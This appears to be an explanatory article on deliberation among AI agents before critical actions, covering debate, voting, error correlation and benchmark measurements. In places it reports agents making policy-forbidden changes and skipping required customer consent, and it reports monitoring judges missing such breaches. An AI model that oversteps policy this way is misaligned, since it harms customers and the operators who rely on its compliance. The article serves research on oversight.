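# Deliberation among AI agents before an action: proposals, critique and stakes

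## What it means for agents to deliberate before acting

In deliberation among AI agents, several agents propose what to do, criticise one another's proposals and, in some designs, stake something on their own judgement before a computer system carries out a single action. The agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from a great deal of text and produce text in reply to what they receive. A developer turns a model into an agent by giving it its own instructions, its own record of the conversation and usually a set of tools. To use a tool, the agent writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that the surrounding software executes as a command, such as looking up or cancelling a booking.

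The agents deliberate at inference time, when people are using a model that has finished training. Their messages to one another do not change the model's internal parameters, which developers adjust during training. Three agents may run on the same model and differ only in their instructions.

Most agent actions don't need deliberation. It matters mainly for critical actions, which *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as tool calls that directly change the outside environment, so that a mistake may be visible to the user or hard to undo. Placing an order is critical by this definition, but reading one is not. Error messages are not a reliable safeguard, because a wrong action often produces none. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) found that automated code edits that locate their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files once the lines had shifted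 by one.

### Three agents and one cancellation

Airline customer service is a common test bed for agents, largely because of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a set of tools and a policy document that the agent must follow. The policy lets a customer cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Business tickets qualify at any time. In other cases, an economy ticket qualifies only if the customer bought travel insurance and has a reason that it covers, such as illness. The cancellation tool does not check these conditions and will cancel any reservation the agent tells it to.

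Suppose a customer booked an economy seat three days ago without insurance. She writes that she is ill and wants a refund. Her ticket is non-refundable under the policy, so the agent should refuse. Agent A, which handles the conversation, is about to cancel the booking. Agents B and C see the case before the cancellation tool call goes through.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and recorded every change to the database. Without safeguards, the agents made a change that the policy forbade in 19.3% of airline conversations, compared with 0.8% of retail conversations, where the rules were simpler.

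Deliberation starts with independent proposals. Each agent reads the policy, the conversation and the booking record, then writes down what it would do before it sees the others' views. No agent changes the booking at this stage. A proposes to cancel because illness is a covered reason, and C also proposes to cancel. B notices that the record shows no insurance and proposes to refuse.

In the critique that follows, B writes that the rule requires insurance as well as a covered reason, and that the policy does not let a customer add insurance after booking. This critique is useful because A and C can check both points against documents they already have. A critique that only urged caution would help them much less.

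Then the agents revise their positions. C may reread the record and switch to refusal, but B may just as easily drop a correct objection because the other two agents disagree.

Some designs add stakes at this point, though many have none. Each agent might put points on its proposal and, under a rule fixed beforehand, forfeit them if an audit later finds a breach of policy. B might risk 50 points and C only five. The main forms of stake are wagers, bids and deposits. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a similar protocol without stakes. Its stages are private proposals, challenge, revision, scoring, a decision and a written minority report. The scoring formula gives more weight to an agent that reports more confidence, but the agent loses nothing if that confidence was misplaced.

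A decision rule then turns the agents' judgements into one outcome. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three in common use: majority vote, a judge, and consensus, which requires that no agent objects. If C still favours cancelling the booking, a majority vote cancels it. Under a consensus rule, B's objection blocks the cancellation. With a judge, the outcome depends on whether the judge accepts B's point. The choice of rule can therefore change what happens to the customer even when the agents' views are the same.

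Finally, the software executes one action or none. If it executes none, it may refuse, ask the customer for a missing fact, or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or a stronger system. Deferring is not always safe. The τ-bench policy permits a transfer to a human only when the request is outside the agent's scope, so transferring this customer, whose request the agent should deny, would also be a mistake, though a less serious one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive checkpoint before a purchase, cancellation, refund or irreversible change.

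Real systems use parts of this procedure. In the one that Yang and colleagues built, one agent proposes actions, and a second agent, which the software consults only about critical actions, answers PASS, REVISE or ABORT. A system's name can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues compare their system with a baseline called "Multi-Agent Debate", but by their description its three agents propose actions independently and then take a majority vote, without critiquing each other's proposals.

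### Where debate came from

The idea of having AI systems argue predates the agents above and had a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive a question or a proposed action, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge does not need to know about the passport beforehand, because Alice has every incentive to bring it up.

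The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment. If this holds, training on the judge's verdicts should reward honesty. They proposed debate as a source of training signal and wrote that a trained system could give its answer without holding the debate. They also considered systems that act, with one debate per action, but these debates would also take place during training. Their aim was to help people supervise AI, and choosing a deployed system's next action was secondary.

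*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When language models were the judges, no method of pooling several of them produced a significant improvement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The same is true among agents, where B's remark about the insurance helps only if whoever decides can see why it matters.

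Debate at inference time dates from 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question separately, pasted the others' answers into each copy's prompt, and asked for an updated answer. They mostly used three agents and two rounds. The method was easy for others to adopt because it only requires sending text to the model, without access to its internals. It scored higher than a majority vote in their tests, but later work has contested this result.

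In the same month, Liang and colleagues reported in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) that once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to reflect seldom yields a new idea, even when the answer is wrong. To counter this, they told one debater to disagree with the other. A judge model ended the debate when it found a solution, or extracted an answer if the rounds ran out.

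No agent in these 2023 experiments took an action that changed anything. Du and colleagues tested arithmetic, school mathematics, biographies, exam questions and chess. Liang and colleagues tested translation and trick arithmetic. The closest any agent came to acting was proposing a chess move, which a chess program scored but which was not played.

### A right answer and a right action

The two kinds of success need different measurements. Tillmann notes that most research on multi-agent debate defines problem-solving as matching a benchmark's reference answer. In such a test, the input is fixed and the evaluator scores the output once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out that the environment also does not change in response to what the model does. A wrong answer only lowers the score, whereas a wrong cancellation changes the record that every later step relies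 on, and somebody has to correct it.

τ-bench therefore scores the record. At the end of a conversation a program compares the database with the one correct final state and, where the task calls for it, checks that the agent gave the customer certain information. The reward is the product of the two checks, so it is either 1 or 0. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a probe that replayed a successful run with a single corrupted database write, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.0. There is no partial credit for a good conversation.

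Agents also need to succeed consistently, since an airline handles the same request many times. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of four, its pass^2 is one half, because only three of the six pairs of runs contain no failure. The best agent they tested in 2024 solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

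Inaction is harder to score. For the customer with the non-refundable ticket the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that never replied would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing at all scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Any method that makes agents more hesitant collects some of these points for free. Im avoids the problem by sorting each conversation into one of four outcomes:

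| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| The task called for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

If agent A goes ahead, the case falls in the bottom left cell, where a change is made that was not due. Objections from B and C can move it to the bottom right, where no change is made and none was due. But in other conversations, the same habit of objecting will move cases from the top left to the top right, where a change that was due is not made. A fair test has to count both effects. The sorting is crude because it records only whether a change occurred, so cancelling the wrong customer's flight would count as correct if some cancellation was due.

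Results from Yang and colleagues show that judging an agent only by whether its actions are correct can be misleading. They report critical action precision, the share of executed critical actions that were correct, alongside the share of tasks completed. On the retail tasks, with the model GPT-OSS-20B, a single agent that could abstain when uncertain had higher precision than the plain agent (89.0% against 83.2%) but completed far fewer tasks (14.3% against 38.0%).

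Reading the conversation also does not settle whether the action was right. Im had a language model judge the transcripts. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database score only 56.2% of the time. Of 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed a forbidden change, the judge passed at least 10. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. These judges worked after the event, whereas B and C review a proposal beforehand, but B and C may make similar mistakes because they are also language models reading a polite conversation.

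The final database can also fail to show that an agent broke the policy. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before any change, but Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can skip this step and still earn full reward. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore audits what an agent did separately from what it said about the policy.

### The argument in six premises

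The argument for deliberation before action has several parts, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one part as evidence for the whole. The full argument is as follows.

1. Agents err on different cases. If A, B and C all overlook the missing insurance, their proposals agree and nothing prompts a second look. Du and colleagues did see debates in which every agent began wrong and the group ended right, so critique can occasionally manage without this premise. A vote cannot.

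2. Exchange corrects more errors than it creates. C coming round to B's view is a correction. B giving way to A and C is a new error, and an experiment has to subtract one from the other.

3. Agents that disagree say so. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. An objection that B keeps to itself cannot affect the decision.

4. Stakes carry information about who is right. B's 50 points against C's five should sway the outcome only if agents in general risk more when they are right than when they are wrong.

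5. The decision rule turns disagreement into better actions. A rule that blocks every contested cancellation stops this one, along with those of customers who did buy insurance and have a covered reason.

6. The gain exceeds what the same budget buys with one agent. The money for three agents and several rounds could also pay for one agent to read the policy twice, or for a stronger model. Prakash's protocol used about 62 times the tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) of a single agent, and a model that graded the written results gave it a lower overall score.

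A design without stakes does not need premise 4. Premise 6 is separate because even if the other five are all true, one agent with the same budget could still do better. The many experiments on question answering can provide evidence about premises 1 to 3, but they are of little use for premise 5 because a question has no equivalent of leaving the booking alone.

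## Independent proposals and how they are combined

Premise 1, that agents err on different cases, matters because of a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He showed that fairly unreliable judges can reach very reliable verdicts by majority vote, as long as their mistakes are independent.

Suppose five agents vote on whether to cancel a booking, and each decides independently and is right with probability 0.7. The majority is right when at least three agents are right. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, so the probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. The probability is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360 for exactly four and 0.7⁵ = 0.168 for all five. These add up to 0.837, so voting removes almost half of the errors a single agent would make. With eleven such agents, the majority is right with probability 0.922.

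*Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out the conditions under which adding agents always raises the accuracy of a majority vote, which approaches 1 as the group grows. The number of agents is odd, and each picks one of exactly two options. The agents are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Nothing outside influences them, and they do not influence one another.

Agents that handle bookings break most of these conditions. Some are more accurate than others, and a vote can overrule the best one. There are often more than two options, because an agent may also abstain or ask the customer a question. Agents must also be right more often than not on each kind of case, and those that are right 70% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time when a customer is ill and uninsured. On those cases a majority of five is right with probability 0.317, which is worse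 than asking one agent. The condition they break most seriously is independence.

### What correlation costs

Error correlation, written ρ, is 0 when two agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are always wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives its cost in a few lines. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If p is the probability of being right, one score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. That shrinking variance is what makes a large group dependable. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead

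p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

This equals the variance for a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of agents is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents count as about 1.8 independent agents, and a hundred count as 1.98. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

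*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a normal approximation to estimate roughly how accurate a vote will be from the effective number of votes. For ten agents that are each right with probability 0.7, the estimated accuracy is about 0.92 if they are independent and about 0.72 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the other nine agents add almost nothing to the accuracy of a single agent, although the approximation is crude for so few effective votes.

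### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared error, since accurate models agree most of the time because they are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example in which models judged the same answers repeatedly. Two of the models seemed to have much more correlated judgements than the rest, but the difference disappeared once the calculation treated correct and incorrect answers separately.

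*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, while 33% would be expected from random picks. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

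Errors coincided more often in pairs of models from the same company than in other pairs, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same tendency with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. So there is little reason to expect better models to err more independently.

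Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models provides when its members share errors. Nine models from seven makers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same accuracies.

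Here too, it made little difference whether two models came from the same maker. Pairs from the same maker had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different makers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different makers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each maker, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes.

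Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on similar tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 judge models on three datasets, which would cap the effective number of votes at about 2.0 on the first two and 1.4 on the third.

Ambiguity in the sentence pairs probably explains part of the result, but not most of it. The models may have had good reasons to depart from the human majority on ambiguous pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Groups of ten simulated human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

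Kohli found that the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and 67.5% for its average member. A panel that barely beats its best member can still be useful, because nobody knows which member is best without an answer key. Disagreement also indicated where the panel was more likely to be wrong. It erred on 9.1% of the pairs where all nine models agreed and on 36.9% of the rest, so about nine in ten of its errors were on pairs where at least one model had dissented.

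For deliberation, this last result may matter more than the accuracy of the vote. The errors are far from independent, so Premise 1 fails in its strong form. A weaker form holds, because when the majority is wrong there is usually some visible disagreement to examine. However, these studies used classification and exam questions, and did not measure how often agents propose the same wrong refund or cancellation.

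### Changing the errors or only the wording

Designers try several ways to make proposals differ, and the easiest is to change how the models produce their text. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Kohli raised the temperature, reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and asked for step-by-step reasoning, each time with the same nine models and sentence pairs.

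| Change | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.5 | 0.393 | 2.17 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.394 | 2.17 |
| Answer options reversed | 0.399 | 2.15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 |

None of the changes lowered the correlation. Step-by-step reasoning raised it, perhaps because the models followed similar arguments to the same wrong answer.

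Many systems sample one model several times instead of using nine models, and temperature then has a limited use. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers from one small model to each of 12,032 exam questions, at the high temperature of 1.5. They split the answers into 16 groups, each with one vote. The best single group was right on 35.8% of the questions and the majority of groups on 40.7%, so a vote could cancel some of the errors that randomness had produced. But on 55% of the questions, none of the 16 groups had the right answer.

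*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting has a limit because, as the samples multiply, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often to that question. If a model wrongly proposes cancelling the uninsured customer's booking in six runs out of ten, a hundred runs will make that answer more likely to win the vote. Temperature helps with occasional slips, but not with something the model usually overlooks.

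Role prompts, which tell one agent to act as a lawyer and another as an accountant, are supported by less evidence than their popularity suggests. Kohli leaves open whether they would change the correlation. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, gave every agent an automatically written expert role. In one of their sample discussions, a music connoisseur names a choir and cites a sentence from the text, then a choir conductor and a music journalist agree and point to the same sentence. The answer was right, but all three agents gave the same reading of the text. A role could change the errors if it made an agent check something the others skip, such as the fare conditions, but that would be more like giving the agent a different task than a different personality.

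The same experiments show that varied wording does not guarantee varied judgement. Kaesberg and colleagues measured how similar the agents' final answers were as text, on a scale where 1 is identical. Telling agents to be critical lowered the similarity from 0.888 to 0.843 and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. In another design, each agent wrote its own answer and then saw only the others' solutions from the previous turn, with no discussion. Similarity fell about as far, to 0.845, but accuracy rose by 7.4 points. Kaesberg and colleagues take their results as a sign that diversity improves performance. Comparing these two designs suggests that the benefit depends on the source of the diversity, and that writing separately helps more than an instruction to be critical. When agents drafted separately only in the first round and then discussed as usual, accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

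Mixing base models changes the errors if the designer selects the models by their mistakes rather than by their brand. Li and colleagues searched all panels of five and seven models and always found one that was more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate models. Swapping at most two members was enough. The models that joined ranked 15th or lower in accuracy, and they replaced models in the top six that had been duplicating one another. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding such a panel requires cases with known answers.

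Agents can also receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gave one model three different inputs for identifying members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper describes the remaining correlation between the versions as weak, which is hard to reconcile with these results. A majority vote of three independent classifiers with the same accuracies would be right 94.3% of the time, which is 7.6 points better than the best version, but the actual vote gained only one point.

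Even so, giving agents different information or tools may be the most promising option for agents that act. If A and C have read only the conversation, sampling more proposals from them won't reveal that the customer has no insurance, but an agent that looks up the booking record can find out. This argument is based on how the errors arise, and it still needs to be tested by measuring error correlation between agents with different tools.

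### Rules for combining proposals

A stricter voting rule reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. If each of the five independent agents approves 70% of the cancellations the policy allows and 30% of those it forbids, a majority vote approves 83.7% of the allowed cancellations and 16.3% of the forbidden ones. Requiring a supermajority of four votes lowers these figures to 52.8% and 3.1%. The airline then makes far fewer forbidden cancellations, but it turns away almost half of the customers who are entitled to cancel.

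Requiring unanimity protects further against wrong approvals, but less so when the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose two agents must both approve a cancellation, and each wrongly approves one forbidden cancellation in ten. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of forbidden cancellations. In general the rate is a² + ρa(1 − a), where a is each agent's rate of wrong approval and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the rate is 4.5%. Requiring a second approval is therefore still worthwhile, but it helps far less than it would if the errors were independent. The opposite rule, under which one approval is enough, suits cases where a missed action is worse than a mistaken one.

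Kaesberg and colleagues made the most direct comparison of decision rules. Three agents, all running on either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, discussed questions from six datasets. Each dataset supplied between 152 and 375 questions, and every experiment ran three times. Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked on a shared answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they discussed for three rounds, wrote separate final answers and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent voted for one answer, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among the answers, or approved as many as it liked. An agent lost nothing by giving points to a wrong answer, so the points were not stakes.

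The table gives average scores in percent. The voting averages exclude approval voting, for a reason explained below. The first three datasets mainly test knowledge, and the last three mainly test reasoning.

| Dataset | 8B: one agent | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
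| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model's results that voting is better for reasoning, by 13.2 points on average, and consensus is better for knowledge, by 2.8 points. The reasoning figure comes from two datasets, StrategyQA, where the difference is only 0.2 points, and MuSR, where it is 26.4. On MuSR, however, the small model often failed to follow the instructions, both alone and under consensus. The larger model followed them, and voting scored slightly lower than consensus. The MMLU result also reversed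 with the larger model, so the rule of thumb holds for four of the six datasets. One agent reasoning step by step beat the averages for both voting and consensus on four of the six.

The voting and consensus conditions also differed in more than the decision rule. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42, and only the voting agents wrote separate final answers. The comparison provides little evidence about the difference between a majority and a supermajority, since two out of three agents meet both thresholds.

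The clearest difference is on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the text and the correct response is to say so. Voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones, where stricter consensus did better still. This resembles the trade-off between acting and refusing in the cancellation example.

More detailed voting rules added little. Ranking gave the best result on SQuAD 2.0 with both models but did worse than a single vote on MMLU and GPQA. Approval voting failed because agents approved nearly everything, leaving 59% of its MMLU discussions tied after the final round.

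Weighting votes by past accuracy also does little for a correlated panel. In Kohli's experiment it raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Sakai and colleagues did somewhat better with a form of delegation, in which a group of samples that disagree among themselves passes part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. A selector that always picked the right answer if any group had given it would have reached 44.7%.

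A judge model can in principle come closer to that ceiling, because it can choose a proposal that only one agent made. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) expresses the expected quality of the judge's choice as s × (the team's best proposal) + (1 − s) × (the team's average proposal), where s is the judge's skill at selecting. Adding a weaker agent lowers the average but may raise the best, so it helps only if s is high enough, and when s is zero the best team is a single agent.

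The judge is usually a language model too, and its errors correlate with those of the agents it judges. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model marks its wrong answer as right. They also underrated more accurate models.

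### Keeping ballots hidden until all are in

Agents can also lose their independence during the vote. If C sees that A has voted to cancel, C may copy A, and the count then includes two votes based on one judgement. Commit-reveal voting prevents this. Each agent first submits a commitment, a code computed from its ballot and a secret random string. The others can't read the ballot from the code. Once every agent has committed, they all disclose their ballots and strings, and anyone can recompute the codes to check that no agent changed its vote. If the agents trust the software that runs the vote, the software can instead withhold the ballots until the deadline.

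Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, tested hidden ballots as part of a procedure for deciding which entries a shared knowledge base should accept. In a simulation, 100 agents reviewed 1,000 entries, with five reviewers per entry. Of the accepted entries, 82.6% were good when ballots were hidden and 74.4% when they were visible, a loss of 8.2 points. In a second simulation with more hostile agents, the loss was 8.6 points. Of the parts of the procedure that Johnson switched off, hidden ballots made the most difference.

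The agents, however, were short scripted programs, not language models. Johnson wrote seven types, and one of them, a tenth of the population, copied the vote of the reviewer with the highest reputation whenever it could see that vote. The result therefore shows how much damage copying would do under these assumptions, but not whether or how often language models copy one another's votes.

Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Hiding the ballots produced no gain, which Johnson attributes to the raters not having seen one another's ratings when they rated the notes. A replay could hardly have shown a gain anyway, since the raters had already decided on their ratings.

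Hidden ballots preserve only the independence that agents already have when they vote. Johnson acknowledges that agents running on the same model share blind spots under any voting procedure.

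## Critique and whether exchange improves on a vote

Premise 2 holds that exchange corrects more errors than it creates. Whether it does depends on how many agents start out right. Suppose 60 agents in 100 are right before they read one another's answers. If a tenth of those 60 then switch to a wrong answer, the group loses six right answers, and 15% of the 40 wrong agents have to correct themselves just to make up the loss. In general, let p be the share of agents that start right, v the rate at which right agents go wrong, and r the rate at which wrong agents become right. Exchange raises average accuracy only when

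(1 − p) × r > p × v.

To justify the money spent on it, a debate must pass this threshold and also correct more errors than a majority vote over independent answers would. Such a vote already removes some errors, as the jury theorem predicts, and it needs no exchange between agents.

### One round of debate

Most experiments use Du and colleagues' procedure with small changes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) includes its exact instructions, which show that a round involves very little.

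Each agent first answers the question alone. The software then sends every agent a new message. With three agents, the message to C contains the previous responses of A and B in full, without their names, followed by C's own. The software repeats the question and instructs C to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice", revise its own and give a final answer. C must put that answer in curly brackets at the end so that a program can find it. A and B get equivalent messages at the same time, and no agent sees another's revision until the next round. After the last round, the program returns the most common final answer.

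In the cancellation case, C would read A's proposal, B's objection about the insurance and its own earlier proposal. The instructions don't require C to look for a flaw in A's reasoning or to respond to B's point. C might do both, or it might adopt whichever answer it saw more often. Debate in these experiments is therefore mostly reading and revising, and any critique is unprompted.

Designs also differ in who reads whom. Choi and colleagues tested debates in which every agent read all the others, each agent read only some of the others, or one central agent read everything and wrote the updated answer.

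### Why the average belief does not move

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that such rounds help. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer and gives that answer with probability 0.6. When the agent reads a round of answers, it adds one to the matching tally for each answer it reads.

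If this agent is in a group of five with identical tallies, it counts five answers, including its own previous one. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its tally becomes 6 to 4 and its belief stays at 0.6. The actual number of right answers varies, and the belief varies with it.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 |
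| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by these probabilities, average exactly 0.6. This process is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. The result holds for any tally. If the right answer has a tally of α out of a total of S, then p = α/S. After the agent reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief is (α + np)/(S + n), which equals p because α = pS.

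The theorem concerns a single agent's belief, but the same example can be used to examine a vote. Before any exchange, the majority of these five agents is right with probability 0.683. After one round, all five have read the same answers and so share a new belief, whether that is 0.8 or 0.3. Averaged over the six rows, their majority is then right with probability 0.667. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their errors are more correlated, so the vote cancels fewer of them.

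The proof requires that the agents whose answers an agent counts share its belief on average. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. When agents differ in ability, they move towards the group's average, which raises the weaker ones and lowers the stronger ones. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of such a group still does not change in expectation if all the agents read one another and all the tallies have the same total.

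The proof depends on agents counting answers without checking the reasons for them. B's refusal adds one to a tally whether or not B mentions the missing insurance. Suppose instead that agents can partly recognise a good reason, so that a right answer adds two and a wrong answer still adds one. In the same group of five, the average belief then rises from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round, and the majority is right with probability 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the vote without exchange. If wrong answers instead come with the more persuasive reasons and add two, the average belief falls to 0.51. The theorem is therefore compatible with useful debate, but only among agents that give right answers more weight than wrong ones.

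### Five agents and seven benchmarks

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues ran five-agent debates on seven benchmarks in subjects including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate design 73.8% and a vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote did better than debate with only five answers per question. A two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others uses fifteen, because each agent answers once alone and twice after reading the others.

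In the Qwen average, the vote's whole lead over debate comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the best debate design scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that design was ahead by 0.2 points. The Llama result is more general, since the best debate design still trailed the vote by 2.3 points without the arithmetic questions. With GPT-4, one round of debate among three agents came within about a point of the vote on each of four benchmarks.

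Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round, as expected of a martingale, but their figures show some larger changes. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics, and it rose by one point on common-sense questions. Accuracy on arithmetic also seems to have dropped sharply before the flat stretch, from 81.4% for single Qwen agents to an average of 54.0% for agents in the first recorded round of debate. A martingale doesn't explain a fall of that size, and reading other answers probably made the agents less accurate on these questions.

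How a program extracts answers can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. Du and colleagues found that debate outperformed voting. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from their Qwen agents by the earlier rules, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When the agents had to mark their final answers in curly brackets, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from agents presenting their answers more clearly after a second attempt.

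Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the updates towards correct answers. In one version, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it. In another, an agent adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of a two-round Qwen debate from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. An idealised version used the answer key to freeze every right answer as soon as it appeared, and reached 82% to 84% in most settings. Those figures overstate what better critique could achieve, because this method gives each agent several guesses and keeps the first right one.

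### The same number of answers without a debate

A fairer comparison lets both methods produce the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports such comparisons for 23 open models from eleven developers. In the basic design, three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control took a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

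| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. Debate and voting differed by more than chance would explain only on common sense, where voting did better. Debaters and voters wrote about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents repeatedly reread one another's responses.

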